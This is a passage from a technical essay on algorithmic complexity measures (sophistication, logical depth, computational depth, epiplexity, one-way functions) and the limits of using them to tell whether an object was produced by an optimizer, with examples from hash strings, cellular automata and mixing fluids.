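bb(s) = length of the shortest program that runs for at least s steps and then halts

The theorem is that for an n-bit string x,

soph_c(x) = bb(depth of x at level c), to within a multiple of log n

provided that c may also shift by a multiple of log n.

The proof has to show that each quantity limits the other. Suppose x has a short model, a program p that halts on every input and outputs x on input d. Given only p and the length of d, we can run p on every input of that length and record the longest running time. A program only slightly longer than p can therefore run at least as long as p takes to produce x from d, so bb of the depth can't be much greater than the length of p.

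Now suppose instead that some near-shortest program of k bits produces x within BB(m) steps. Run all k-bit programs in parallel and list their outputs in order of appearance. Also run all m-bit programs, and draw a line across the list whenever one of them halts. There are at most 2^m lines, and x appears above the last of them. The block of outputs between two lines that contains x can serve as its model. The block can be identified by the number of lines before it, which takes about m bits to specify. At most 2^(k-j) blocks can contain 2^j outputs or more, so a block of about 2^j outputs takes at most about k - j bits to identify. Picking out x within the block takes another j bits, for a total of at most about k bits.

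The theorem is bad news for detection. At c = 0 the hash string has a depth of about 2^40 steps. This is almost nothing on the Busy Beaver scale, since a program that counts to 2^40 and stops needs perhaps a few dozen bits. Counting to 2^203, which exceeds the age of the universe in Planck units, takes hardly any more bits. Even raising 2 to the power of the running time adds only a constant number of bits. Every feasible search, from a single try to one lasting the age of the universe, therefore falls within the bottom few dozen bits of the scale, a range smaller than the theorem's margin of error.

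A string with a sophistication of many thousands of bits would have a greater logical depth than any physical process could produce. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) proves a similar result for effective complexity, a measure closely related to sophistication. When a string's effective complexity is above a certain threshold, its depth must be astronomically large, while below the threshold its depth can be arbitrarily small. The paper compares this sudden change to a phase transition. An observer who somehow knew that an object was highly sophisticated would have evidence of a computation that no known optimizer could have performed.

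The models of such strings also contain little that is specific to the strings. In *Algorithmic statistics*, Vereshchagin and Alexander Shen show that when a string needs a long model, that model can consist almost entirely of information about which programs halt. They imagine digitizing an old recording full of dust and scratches. If the best model consisted of the original music and a description of the noise, finding it would restore the recording. But if the model consists mostly of information about which programs halt, two unrelated recordings could give the same "restored" version.

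One proposed remedy is to accept a model only if a short program that halts on every input can compute it from x. Antunes and colleagues report that this stricter version can be much larger than ordinary sophistication, and that some statistical experiments produce large values with non-negligible probability.

### Small choices that change the value

The value of sophistication can depend heavily on the significance level. Antunes and colleagues prove that there is a constant e such that, for every large enough c, infinitely many strings satisfy

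soph_c(x) - soph_(c + e log c)(x) ≥ 3/4 × length of x

The level c doesn't have to grow with the string. For a million-bit string of this kind, allowing a few more bits would lower the sophistication by at least 750,000, or three quarters of the string's length. A slightly larger change in c can replace three quarters with any fraction below 1.

The strings in the proof are almost random. A long model shortens their description by only a few bits more than c, so a small increase in c makes a much simpler model acceptable. Likewise, the set of all 256-bit strings becomes an acceptable model for the hash string at c = 30, but sophistication drops by only about 10 bits because the earlier model was already short.

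Antunes and Lance Fortnow had earlier proposed "coarse sophistication" as a repair. It adds the extra bits to the score instead of fixing their number in advance:

coarse sophistication of x = min over c of { c + soph_c(x) }

The hash string's coarse sophistication is still about 10 bits, because switching to the set of all 256-bit strings would save 10 bits but add 30. Coarse sophistication can't exceed roughly half of a string's length n, because using the string itself as the model gives a total of K(x), using all n-bit strings gives about n - K(x), and the smaller of these is at most n/2.

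This prevents sudden drops, but Antunes and colleagues mention the objection that slightly changing how heavily the formula counts c can still change the result drastically. Physical objects also still score low, because coarse sophistication is never more than c + soph_c(x), so it is small whenever ordinary sophistication is small for some small c.

Bloem and colleagues raise the more basic objection that sophistication depends on the choice of universal machine. Switching to a machine that alters Kolmogorov complexity by only a constant can change sophistication much more, because it can move a model across the cutoff at K(x) + c and make a completely different model the simplest one that qualifies.

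Some early proposals took the shortest program for x and measured the length of the part that names a machine. Bloem and colleagues point out that a universal machine can use a very inefficient naming scheme for other machines, such as 2^i zeros for machine number i. A machine with an ordinary description of 400 bits would then have a name too long to store in the observable universe. Kolmogorov complexity is hardly affected, because a program can start with the name of a more efficient universal machine and continue in that machine's language. Measuring each model by its own Kolmogorov complexity, as the set-based definition does, avoids this particular problem.

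Sophistication doesn't prevent what Bloem and colleagues call underfitting, where too much information ends up outside the model. A universal machine would be a perfect model for everything, since it has a fixed size and can produce any string from its shortest program. Definitions exclude it by requiring models to halt on every input, but a universal machine that stops after some enormous number of steps meets that requirement. Bloem and colleagues set the limit with the Ackermann function, which a computer can calculate but which grows far faster than any exponential. The capped machine behaves exactly like the original on any program that anyone could run to the end. They show that for some choices of universal machine, the capped version is the selected model for all but a few exotic strings, so even the faces and plot twists in a film would count as random detail.

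For example, the shortest description of the batch of 1,000 hash strings is about 220,000 bits long, of which 4,000 define SHA-256. An alternative model is the set of everything that programs of up to 220,000 bits can output within 2^100 steps. Describing this set might take a few hundred bits, and picking out the batch takes at most 220,000 more. Once c reaches a few hundred, the sophistication of the batch therefore falls from 4,000 bits to a few hundred, and the definition of SHA-256 no longer counts as structure.

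Overfitting is the opposite problem. Bloem and colleagues show that some universal machines add a large constant to the length of every model except sets with a single member. On such a machine, the only acceptable model of x may be the set containing just x, and the sophistication of a sequence of coin tosses then equals its Kolmogorov complexity.

These machines may be contrived, and raising c by a few hundred bits may cancel out most of the differences between reasonable ones. But with c that high, the capped machine is available as a model for every object with a feasible history, so nearly everything scores close to zero. At lower values of c, the score can reflect a target, as with the hash string, but it depends on the machine. *Two problems for sophistication* (2015), which presents the objections in full, suggests that sophistication may be impossible to quantify objectively.

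### Effective complexity

Physicists arrived at a similar measure by a different route. Gell-Mann and Lloyd define the effective complexity of an object as the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities. Ay and colleagues make this precise using probability distributions instead of sets. They score a distribution E by its "total information",

K(E) + H(E)

where H(E) is the entropy of E, or roughly the average number of bits needed to pick out one outcome. A good theory of x is a distribution for which x is a typical outcome and whose total information is close to K(x). The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among the good theories. Coin tosses score low, as they should, and Antunes and colleagues note that for an n-bit string the measure agrees with sophistication to within a multiple of log n. Without further restrictions, it therefore has the same difficulty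 with physical objects.

Yet Gell-Mann believed that frozen accidents produce most of the effective complexity around us, which is consistent only if one restricts which theories are allowed. According to Antunes and colleagues, Gell-Mann and Lloyd suggested limiting how long the program for a distribution may run, which would exclude a theory that derives a genome by simulating the whole history of life. Ay and colleagues also discuss constraining the distributions so that a theory has to fit certain features of the object.

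Choosing those features is partly subjective. Gell-Mann used to illustrate complexity with three neckties, whose patterns ranged from repeated stripes to an elaborate hand-painted design. He ignored any soup or wine stains, but a dry cleaner would treat the stains as the regularity and the pattern as incidental. Similarly, an observer who wants preserved accidents to count as structure has to decide beforehand that they are the features of interest.

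## Estimating the measures on real data, and what the estimates miss

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity (K), logical depth or sophistication for every string, so we have to estimate them for real objects. Estimates of K at least err only upward. The length of any program that prints an object is an upper bound on its K, so the size of a compressed file plus the fixed length of the decompressor is also an upper bound.

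Depth and sophistication have no useful bound of this kind, because their definitions count only programs or models that come within c bits of K. Suppose the best known program for an object is 1,000 bits long and runs for a year. If someone later finds a 900-bit program that finishes in a second, the object turns out to be shallow. If the 900-bit program takes a century, the object may be far deeper than it seemed. The running time of the best known program can therefore overestimate or underestimate depth, and the length of the best known model can do the same for sophistication.

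### What a file compressor measures

Most popular compressors descend from algorithms that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in the 1970s. The 1977 version reads a file from left to right. At each point it looks for the longest upcoming stretch that has already occurred, and writes an instruction to copy it. For "01" repeated a million times, the compressed file amounts to "write 0, write 1, then go back two places and copy 1,999,998 symbols".

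If data compress to a much shorter file, that is good evidence of a pattern, because coin tosses rarely have a short description. Failure to compress is much weaker evidence that there is no pattern. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, 2016) points out that popular compressors exploit only statistical regularities, which in practice means repetition. Stretches of the first million binary digits of pi seem to repeat no more often than in coin tosses, so the compressed file is about a million bits long, although a 1,600-bit program prints the digits.

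The same thing happens with the strings whose hashes begin with 40 zeros. A batch of 1,000 takes up 256,000 bits but can be described in about 220,000, including the definition of SHA-256. A compressor would save none of the roughly 36,000 bits of difference, because it searches for repeats and the strings share none that it could find. Compressing a single string would probably make it longer, since the file must also include instructions for unpacking it.

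Compressed size also depends on the data's encoding. Zenil and colleagues use the example of a string that alternates 0 and 1. Its entropy is at the maximum when measured one bit at a time, because half the bits are zeros and half are ones, but zero when measured in blocks of two bits, because every block is the same. K hardly changes when a short reversible program re-encodes the data, but compressed size can change completely. If you encrypt a file of a million zeros with a published key, K rises by at most the length of the key and the encryption program, but an ordinary compressor that shrank the original file to almost nothing can't shrink the encrypted one.

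Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2015), in *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results*, describe the time needed to decompress a file as a practical approximation to logical depth. But a Lempel–Ziv decompressor mostly copies, so its running time mostly reflects the length of the file. By this estimate, the digits of pi are as shallow as an equally long sequence of coin tosses. A similar shortcut for estimating sophistication is to smooth away fine detail, for instance in an image, and compress what remains.

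### Running every small program

Zenil and colleagues estimate the complexity of short strings without a compressor. Their "coding theorem method" uses Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a small table of rules. Machines with four states and two symbols are few enough to run them all. Any of them that ever halts does so within 107 steps, so a machine that is still running after that never will. If D(x) is the fraction of halting machines that output x, the estimate is

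CTM(x) = -log2 D(x)

This method uses the coding theorem in reverse, since strings that many programs produce should have low complexity. Running 3.7 billion four-state machines took four hours, and running 9.7 trillion five-state machines took 450 days.

The method can detect patterns that involve no repetition. For a list of successive whole numbers in binary, it found a small machine that counts. It also gives the string 101010010101 an estimate of 29 bits, against 37.4 for the highest-scoring string in the same comparison, which means that small machines output the first string about 340 times as often. A 12-bit string can't contain 29 bits of information. Most of that figure is an additive constant that depends on the choice of machine, so only the difference between the estimates is informative.

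Zenil and colleagues have exact values only for strings of up to 12 bits. For longer strings they use the "block decomposition method", which cuts the string into blocks and adds up

CTM(block) + log2(number of times the block occurs)

over all the different blocks. In their example, an alternating string of 18 bits contains seven overlapping 12-bit blocks, of which four are 010101010101 and three are 101010101010. With CTM values of 26.99 for each block, the total is 57.6 bits, more than three times the length of the string.

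The formula can also fall far below K. When the blocks don't overlap, shuffling them doesn't change the result. Only 4,096 different 12-bit blocks exist, and each occurs about 20 times in a million coin tosses. At roughly 37 bits per distinct block plus 4 for its count, the total is about 170,000 bits, although K is almost certainly close to a million. Zenil and colleagues prove an upper bound on K that includes a term for the arrangement of the blocks, but the estimate omits it.

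They report that their method gives the opening digits of pi a lower complexity than entropy does. But a five-state machine is surely too small to calculate pi, so the result shows only that small machines often happen to output those short strings. They acknowledge that on longer strings the method gradually loses accuracy and behaves like entropy unless someone extends the table of exact values.

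Extending the table far enough to help with the hash string is infeasible, because a program that contains SHA-256 needs around 4,000 bits. Specifying any one of the 9.7 trillion five-state machines takes about 43 bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of machines to run.

The method is most useful for data too short to compress. Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér applied it to the recorded behaviour of ants, fruit flies and rats, and found that the flies' flight was not random even without external stimuli. They also estimated logical depth from the running time of the smallest machine that outputs a sequence. This approach can't measure great depth either, because the survey of five-state machines stopped each one after 500 steps, whereas the search behind the hash string took a trillion trials.

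### Computational depth

One could instead build the limit on computing time into the definition of complexity. The time-bounded complexity of x is

K^t(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x within t steps }

where t usually depends on the length of x. A computer can calculate this in principle by running every program that is no longer than a plain copy of x for t steps. Compressors are a crude version of the same idea. As *Algorithmic statistics* explains, for every computable upper bound on K there is a computable time bound t that does at least as well, apart from a constant.

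With SHA-256 treated as known, the search programs described earlier give K^t for the hash string. With time for 2^j trials, K^t is 256 - j bits, which falls to a minimum of 216 bits at j = 40.

Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth* (2006), turn this into a measure of how much an observer loses by being in a hurry:

computational depth of x at time t = K^t(x) - K(x)

Computational depth, like logical depth, is low for both a string of zeros and a record of coin tosses. The hash string's computational depth is 40 - j bits for an observer with time for 2^j trials, or about 20 bits if the observer has time for a million. Logical depth describes the same trade-off by fixing the number of extra bits and measuring the time needed to produce the string.

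Fortnow (2026), in a blog post also called *Computational Depth*, recalls that he wanted a way to measure useful information and found Bennett's definition hard to work with. The simpler measure has become popular since 2020 among researchers who study how hard it is to compute complexity itself, and more than half of the 2006 paper's roughly 90 citations date from those years.

Computational depth works as evidence in much the same way as randomness deficiency. Give each string the weight 2^-K^t(x), so that strings with short, fast programs get the most weight. By definition,

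2^-K^t(x) = 2^-(computational depth of x) × 2^-K(x)

The terms 2^-K(x) add up to at most 1, so strings with a depth of d bits or more have a total weight of at most 2^-d. Antunes and colleagues restate a theorem that these weights dominate any distribution whose cumulative probabilities a program can calculate fast enough. The chance that such a source produces an object with d bits of computational depth is therefore at most 2^-d times a constant.

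There are still many deep strings. Fewer than half of all 1,000-bit strings have a program of 998 bits or less that finishes within 2^1000 steps. If the others are listed in alphabetical order, 100 bits are enough to give the position of any of the first 2^100. Each of these strings therefore has a K of little more than 100, but a program that produces it within 2^1000 steps needs at least 999 bits, so its computational depth is close to 900 bits.

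*Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) shows that if certain standard but unproved conjectures about hard problems hold, an efficient process can't increase a string's computational depth. This is the counterpart of Bennett's slow growth law, and the paper shows that it needs some such assumption. The paper also gives a method for finding a solution to a logical formula whenever at least one solution is shallow enough. If the method fails on a formula that has solutions, they must all be deeper, which fits the example of the hash string.

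The main objection to logical depth still applies, because the definition subtracts K, which nobody can compute. Moser's *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* calls the measure only "half polynomial" for this reason. Replacing K with a second time-bounded complexity that has a longer time limit would make the measure computable. For the hash string, an observer with time for a million trials needs 236 bits and one with time for a billion needs 226, a difference of 10 bits.

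Moser treats depth in general as a comparison between two classes of observers, and gives the example of a book of Chinese poetry, which looks almost random to someone who can't read Chinese but has much to offer a reader who studies it. Comparing two people who can't read Chinese would reveal nothing about the poems. Likewise, if a fast compressor and a slow one both fail to compress a file, there is no gap between them, however deep the file is.

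### Structure that a limited observer can learn

*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, shows that just replacing K with the time-limited K^t in the definition of sophistication makes the measure useless. A universal machine with a timer, much like the capped machine in Bloem and colleagues' objection, then serves as a model for every string, so every string has almost no sophistication.

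Finzi and colleagues avoid this by requiring more from a model. It has to be a program P that can do two things within a time limit T: generate random samples, and calculate the exact probability of any given string. A universal machine with a timer can generate strings from random programs easily enough, but calculating the probability of a particular string would mean finding the programs that output it. Among the models that qualify, let P* be the one that minimizes

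length of P + average of log2(1/P(X))

where X is the data, treated as a random outcome of some source. The length of P* is the "epiplexity" of the source, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy, or the part that still looks random to an observer with time T.

The hash example has high epiplexity if the batch is large enough. Suppose a model makes 2^j random draws and outputs the first whose hash begins with 40 zeros, or an arbitrary draw if none does. It gives each qualifying string a probability of about 2^(j-256), which saves j bits per string. With 1,000 strings, the saving exceeds the 4,000 bits needed to define SHA-256 once j is above 4, or about 16 draws per string. The epiplexity of the source then jumps from almost nothing to about 4,000 bits.

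Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the models to neural networks. Counting the bits in a network's weights would overstate how much it learned, so they estimate that amount from its loss during training. They record the loss on each piece of data before the network trains on it, which is the number of bits the network needs to encode that piece. Their simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens and then levels off, the estimate is a million bits. Random data give an estimate near zero because the loss never falls, and very simple data give a low one because the loss falls almost at once.

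This estimate subtracts one upper bound from another, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A more rigorous method trains a "student" network on text generated by a "teacher" network and adds up the bits needed to steer the student at each step. This method gives an explicit code for the student but takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler estimates are typically several times larger, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method provides a low-compute signal from a single batch of data.

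In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata with 64 cells, in which a rule decides each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits can specify any of them. They trained networks of various sizes to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row, and measured epiplexity and entropy over 100 million tokens of output. Under rule 15 the networks soon predicted perfectly, so both measures were low. Under rule 30 the networks made no progress, and the output looked like pure noise. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the data had high epiplexity and moderate entropy.

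All three programs are about equally short and none has a goal, so the experiment measures how much there is for a network of a given size to learn, not how complicated the source is. In a related experiment, the networks had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells with up to 5 of the starting cells hidden. Hiding cells barely lengthens the program that generates the data, but the measured epiplexity rose with each hidden cell because the networks had to learn to infer what was missing, and the computation they needed grew exponentially.

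Epiplexity avoids one serious objection to sophistication, that simple laws of physics plus chance could account for any physical object. Finzi and colleagues accept that a program might model natural data by simulating basic physics, but no real observer could run it. An observer with realistic limits needs a longer model that describes the regularities directly. They measured epiplexity on 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. Web text had the most, followed by chess games and then images, where over 99% of the information was random detail.

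Epiplexity still depends on arbitrary choices. Its value can jump when the time limit or the amount of data changes slightly, as in the hash example. More computing power can even lower it. With rule 54, networks that could work through the intermediate steps suddenly did better above a certain budget, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. The measured epiplexity then fell abruptly. The proven lower bound is also small. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that some sources of n-bit strings have an epiplexity of at least about log n, which is about 20 for a million bits.

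Epiplexity is a property of a source, but an observer trying to detect an optimizer usually has only one object. A long text or a large image can stand in for many samples, but the single hash string can't. The estimate would fail even for the batch of 1,000 strings. The true epiplexity is about 4,000 bits, but a network trained on the strings would have to learn to compute SHA-256 before its loss could fall.

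### Patterns that no efficient test can find

An observer who thinks to apply SHA-256 can confirm the pattern in the hash string in a microsecond. Cryptographers can make strings whose patterns are much better hidden. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length.

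Suppose a generator with a 4,000-bit program turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output can be described in at most 4,256 bits, and its randomness deficiency relative to coin tossing is over 995,000 bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and be certain that the string did not come from coin tosses. If the generator is secure, an observer with realistic resources and no knowledge of the seed would see nothing unusual.

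Finzi and colleagues prove that such strings count as noise under epiplexity, because any good model of the output could be used to tell it from coin tosses. A model that saves 20 bits on a string gives it at least 2^20 times the probability that coin tosses would, and at most one string in 2^20 can receive that much. A model that regularly saved 20 bits on the generator's output would therefore distinguish it from coin tosses. No efficient test can do that, so an efficient model can save hardly any bits, and the generator has almost maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

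Encrypted files are similar. In Bennett's example of a text scrambled with coin tosses, the key is as long as the message and the result has no pattern. But a modern cipher uses a key of perhaps 256 bits for a message of any length, so a long encrypted text can be described much more briefly by the compressed text, the key and the encryption program. The numerical software library Jax makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on. The coding theorem method found the machine that counts only because the machine's output was not encrypted.

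Secure pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A computer can evaluate a one-way function efficiently, but given the output for a random input, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to factor the product.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string within time t, is "mildly hard on average" to compute. This means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm, including randomized ones, gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough. The theorem holds for any polynomial time bound t that is at least slightly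 larger than n.

If one-way functions exist, an observer has no efficient algorithm that computes K^t reliably. Part of the reason is that an algorithm that computed K^t correctly for every string could tell any generator's output from coin tosses. Coin tosses almost always have a high K^t, while a generator's output always has a low one, since the seed and the program describe it.

But an algorithm that is right for nearly all strings might still be wrong for every output of the generator, because the outputs are so rare. The generator above has at most 2^256 outputs among 2^1,000,000 possible strings. Liu and Pass solve this with generators that stretch their seeds only slightly and lose very little of the seed's randomness. For example, a generator that turns each 980-bit seed into a different 1,000-bit string produces about one in a million of all 1,000-bit strings. An algorithm that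 errs on fewer than one string in 100 million must then be right for about 99% of the outputs. Apart from the fixed number of bits needed to describe the generator, the algorithm would detect that these outputs are 20 bits simpler than coin tosses.

An approximate answer is no easier to get. Guessing that every 1,000-bit string has a complexity of 1,000 is correct to within about 20 bits for all but one string in a million, but it is useless for detection because it gives strings with a pattern the same complexity as strings without one. Liu and Pass show that any efficient algorithm that does even slightly better than this kind of guess could be used to break one-way functions.

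The link also holds in the other direction. Suppose a function runs a program and outputs the result together with the program's length. Someone who could reverse this function could find K^t(x) by looking for a program of each possible length that outputs x, starting with the shortest. So if K^t(x) is hard to find, the function is hard to reverse, which makes it one-way. Without one-way functions, there would be no secure encryption of the usual kind, but observers could compute K^t for nearly all random strings.

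The original theorem concerns uniformly random strings, which an observer typically doesn't want to examine, but later results cover other sources. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) shows that one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient source produces strings that are hard, on average, to compress to nearly their Kolmogorov complexity. It builds on a result by Ilango, Ren and Santhanam about approximating Kolmogorov complexity defined without a time limit. So if one-way functions exist, every practical compressor performs badly on some source that is quick to run.

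The same assumption weakens the simpler estimate of epiplexity, which relies on a rule called symmetry of information. Under this rule, describing two objects together takes as many bits as describing one and then describing the other given the first. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) recounts earlier proofs that the rule fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist.

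Liu and Pass called the existence of one-way functions the most important open problem in cryptography. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (June 2026) still states their theorem as an equivalence and distinguishes it from limits on proving that a string is random, such as Chaitin's. Chaitin's theorem would hold even for an observer with unlimited time, while Liu and Pass's theorem is about what an observer can compute in limited time.

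Failing to find a pattern therefore never shows that no optimizer was at work. The maker may have encrypted the object or pursued a goal that the observer hasn't thought of, and a string like Bennett's scrambled text would look random even to someone who could compute K exactly. How much the failure counts against an optimizer depends on which optimizers the observer expected. Suppose the odds of an optimizer are even beforehand, and 90% of the optimizers likely to be present would leave a pattern that a compressor could detect. If the compressor saves nothing, the probability of an optimizer falls from 1 in 2 to about 1 in 11, but it would stay at 1 in 2 if all the likely makers encrypted their work.

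## Ruling out natural processes: mixing fluids, cellular automata, molecules and genomes

An observer can miss an optimizer by finding no pattern in an object, or can credit an optimizer with a pattern that an undirected process would have produced anyway. We can see how easily the second mistake happens by trying the measures on things that nobody planned.

### Coffee and cream

Coffee and cream begin as two plain layers, mix into swirls that would take a long time to describe, and end up uniformly brown. Aaronson and colleagues tried to measure this rise and fall in complexity by simulating the cup on a square grid. The top half starts as cream, written as ones, and the bottom half as coffee, written as zeros. In their "interacting" version, each step swaps a pair of neighbouring cells with different contents, so two particles can never share a cell. In the "non-interacting" version, every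 cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number of them can share a cell.

Kolmogorov complexity would be highest for a thoroughly mixed cup, and sophistication would stay low throughout. Aaronson and colleagues therefore use "apparent complexity", the complexity of a smoothed copy of the state. To estimate it, they replace each cell with the average over a small square around it, sort the averages into three classes (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream), compress the result with gzip, and measure the size of the compressed file. They estimate entropy by compressing the unsmoothed grid.

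In both versions, entropy rose, while apparent complexity first rose and then fell. Peak complexity grew roughly in proportion to the width of the grid, and the time to reach it grew with the square of the width. Aaronson and colleagues had expected the peak's growth to be linear because each row starts out uniform, so they presumed that complexity would develop along only one dimension.

Part of the rise came from the smoothing. Where cream shades gradually into coffee, some row of the grid has averages close to the boundary between two classes. Tiny fluctuations put its cells in one class or the other at random, and gzip has to encode the resulting random pattern. To reduce this effect, Aaronson and colleagues switched to seven classes and moved any cell that was one class away from the most common class in its row into that class. After this correction, the curve for the interacting version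 still rose and fell, but the curve for the non-interacting version flattened out at a lower level.

They also prove that the non-interacting version never becomes complex. Each cream particle takes its own random walk, so the expected amount of cream in a cell depends only on the cell's row and the time. If the smoothing squares are large enough, the actual amounts almost certainly stay close to the expected ones. After the correction, a program can then calculate the whole smoothed image from the grid's width n and the number of steps t, so its complexity is at most

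log2 n + log2 t + constant

For a grid 100 cells wide after 10,000 steps, the first two terms add up to about 20 bits. But the proof requires squares much more than 54 cells wide on a grid of that width with ten shades of grey, so it is more informative about very large grids than about the simulated ones.

Nobody has such a proof for the interacting version, and the evidence that it becomes complex is weaker than it looks from the curves. The size of a compressed file is only an upper bound on complexity, as Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge. They also found nearly the same straight-line fit for the growth of the peak in both versions before making the correction. Since the rise in the non-interacting version was an artefact, the straight line alone is poor evidence of real structure in the interacting one.

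If the swirls are as complex as they look, a rule with no target can produce high apparent complexity. Apparent complexity would also miss the 256-bit string whose hash begins with 40 zeros, because the string's bits look like coin tosses and their averages all stay near one half. Aaronson and colleagues defend smoothing because large features are the easiest to observe. That is reasonable for coffee, but the maker of an object may have put everything that matters into the fine detail that smoothing removes.

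Using logical depth might keep an observer from mistaking the swirls of mixing fluids in a cup for the work of an optimizer, since Aaronson and colleagues note that a computer need not take long to generate such a state. They count this as an objection to depth as a measure of complexity, but it helps an observer rule out the cup. However, other undirected processes seem to produce patterns with high logical depth.

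### Short rules and long computations

In rule 30, one of the cellular automata from the epiplexity experiments, each cell takes its left neighbour's colour, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. Starting from a single black cell, this produces a growing triangle that looks largely disordered. The central column looks so random that people have used it to generate random numbers.

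The rule takes only eight bits to specify, so a million cells of the column have a randomness deficiency of nearly a million bits relative to coin tossing. If no shortcut exists for calculating them, the cells are also logically deep. Yet nobody designed the rule to do anything; it was found in a survey of the simplest possible rules.

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram considers whether any general feature separates purposeful artefacts from natural objects. He says that looking simple is, in practice, a fairly good sign that an object is an artefact, although crystals and bubbles are exceptions. He attributes this to engineers having to foresee what their devices will do, a constraint that nature doesn't have. But the simplicity may only reflect current engineering methods, and Wolfram expects more advanced technology to achieve even simple purposes through complicated behaviour.

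Finding a purpose that fits an object doesn't rule out a natural process either. According to Wolfram, we talk about a system's purpose when that is simpler than describing its mechanism. We do this even for physical systems that minimize energy, which involve nothing we would normally call intelligence.

Wolfram argues that no signal can be easy to describe as the solution to a problem but hard to explain by any mechanism, because a simple program can always search through the possibilities until one solves the problem. The hash string seems to be such a signal, but his argument applies to it too. A long search doesn't rule out a natural process either, since many natural systems do more computation than the systems we build for a purpose.

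This argument shows that a string alone cannot prove it was produced for a purpose, but an observer only needs to compare probabilities. A natural process could conceivably toss coins, compute SHA-256 and stop at 40 zeros, but we know of none that does and have no reason to expect one. Delahaye and Vidal (2016), in *Organized Complexity*, imagine walking through a forest and finding a million binary digits of pi engraved on a tree trunk. They would first suspect a hoax, and would consider a physical mechanism only if no human had done it. The digits rule out chance, but we judge a hoax more likely than a natural mechanism because of what we know about people and trees.

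### The smallest rule for a job

Wolfram allows one possible exception, which is that a system may be more likely to have been made for a purpose if it is the minimal one that achieves it. Under rule 254, a cell turns black if it or either neighbour is black, so a single black cell grows into a plain black triangle. Rule 30 also produces a steadily expanding pattern, but it does much else, so someone who wanted only steady expansion would more plausibly have chosen rule 254.

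Wolfram's main example is a cellular automaton that doubles the width of a block of cells. The following figures come from Wolfram's captions and Wolfram's notes:

| Rule | Colours | Steps for a block of width n | Steps for width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in the style of traditional engineering | 6 | 2n² + n | 210 |
| Faster design that works in parallel | 4 | 3n | 30 |
| Fastest three-colour rule from a large search | 3 | 3n - 1 | 29 |
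| A slow three-colour rule from the same search | 3 | 2(n² - n + 1) | 182 |

The search in effect covered all 7.6 trillion three-colour rules and found 4,277 that work. That is about one rule in 1.8 billion, so a working rule represents about 31 bits of optimization.

The example also shows that minimality is an unreliable test of purpose. The six-colour rule has an obvious purpose but is far from minimal, and Wolfram says the same of traditional engineering generally. The test is also ambiguous, because "minimal" could mean having the fewest colours or taking the fewest steps. All 4,277 successful rules use the same number of colours but differ greatly in the number of steps they take.

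Checking that a rule is minimal is also difficult, because the observer has to rule out every smaller rule, and no general method can do that for every task. Even checking that a rule performs its task can be hard. Wolfram mentions one that appears to double every block but first fails at a width of 24.

Some things are minimal without having a maker. Surface tension, for example, pulls a soap bubble into a shape that encloses its air with close to the smallest possible surface. Wolfram also points out that any procedure for finding minimal rules could occur in nature without a purpose.

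An observer who can choose the purpose after seeing the rule will find that almost any rule is a minimal way of achieving some purpose. Rule 30 takes only eight bits to specify, so it is close to the shortest way of producing its own central column. Wolfram notes that few people would regard producing that column as a meaningful purpose unless they shared the framework of his book. That seems right, but then the test depends more on whether the purpose was plausible beforehand than on whether the rule is minimal. The test also requires access to the rule, which an observer with only the output lacks.

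More than two decades later, in *What's Special about Life?* (2025), Wolfram is more hopeful that purpose leaves a general trace. He started with a rule that does nothing and changed it at random, one entry at a time, discarding any change that took the result further from a chosen goal. One goal was a row with equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps, which took about 4,000 mutations to reach exactly.

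The patterns that led to such rows tended to contain repeated motifs, partly independent modules and small patches of disorder. Their compressed sizes were mostly between those of the simple and the disordered patterns that random rules produce. In the runs Wolfram tracked, compressed size typically rose and then fell as the rule got closer to the goal.

This supports the idea that selection for a simple goal leaves regularities behind, but a middling compressed size is weak evidence of selection, because a page that is half noise and half blank would also have one. The regularities also depend on how demanding the goal is. When Wolfram selected patterns for surviving exactly 50 steps, most of the successful ones worked for no obvious reason. The motifs and modules appear in the whole 50-step pattern, and an observer who had only the last row would see three blocks of colour.

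### Molecules as a sign of life

Astrobiologists face this problem because a probe on another world may find unfamiliar molecules with no record of how they formed. Assembly theory, whose leading proponents include the chemist Leroy Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker, is meant to identify molecules that only life or technology would make in quantity. Its main measure, the assembly index, is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused.

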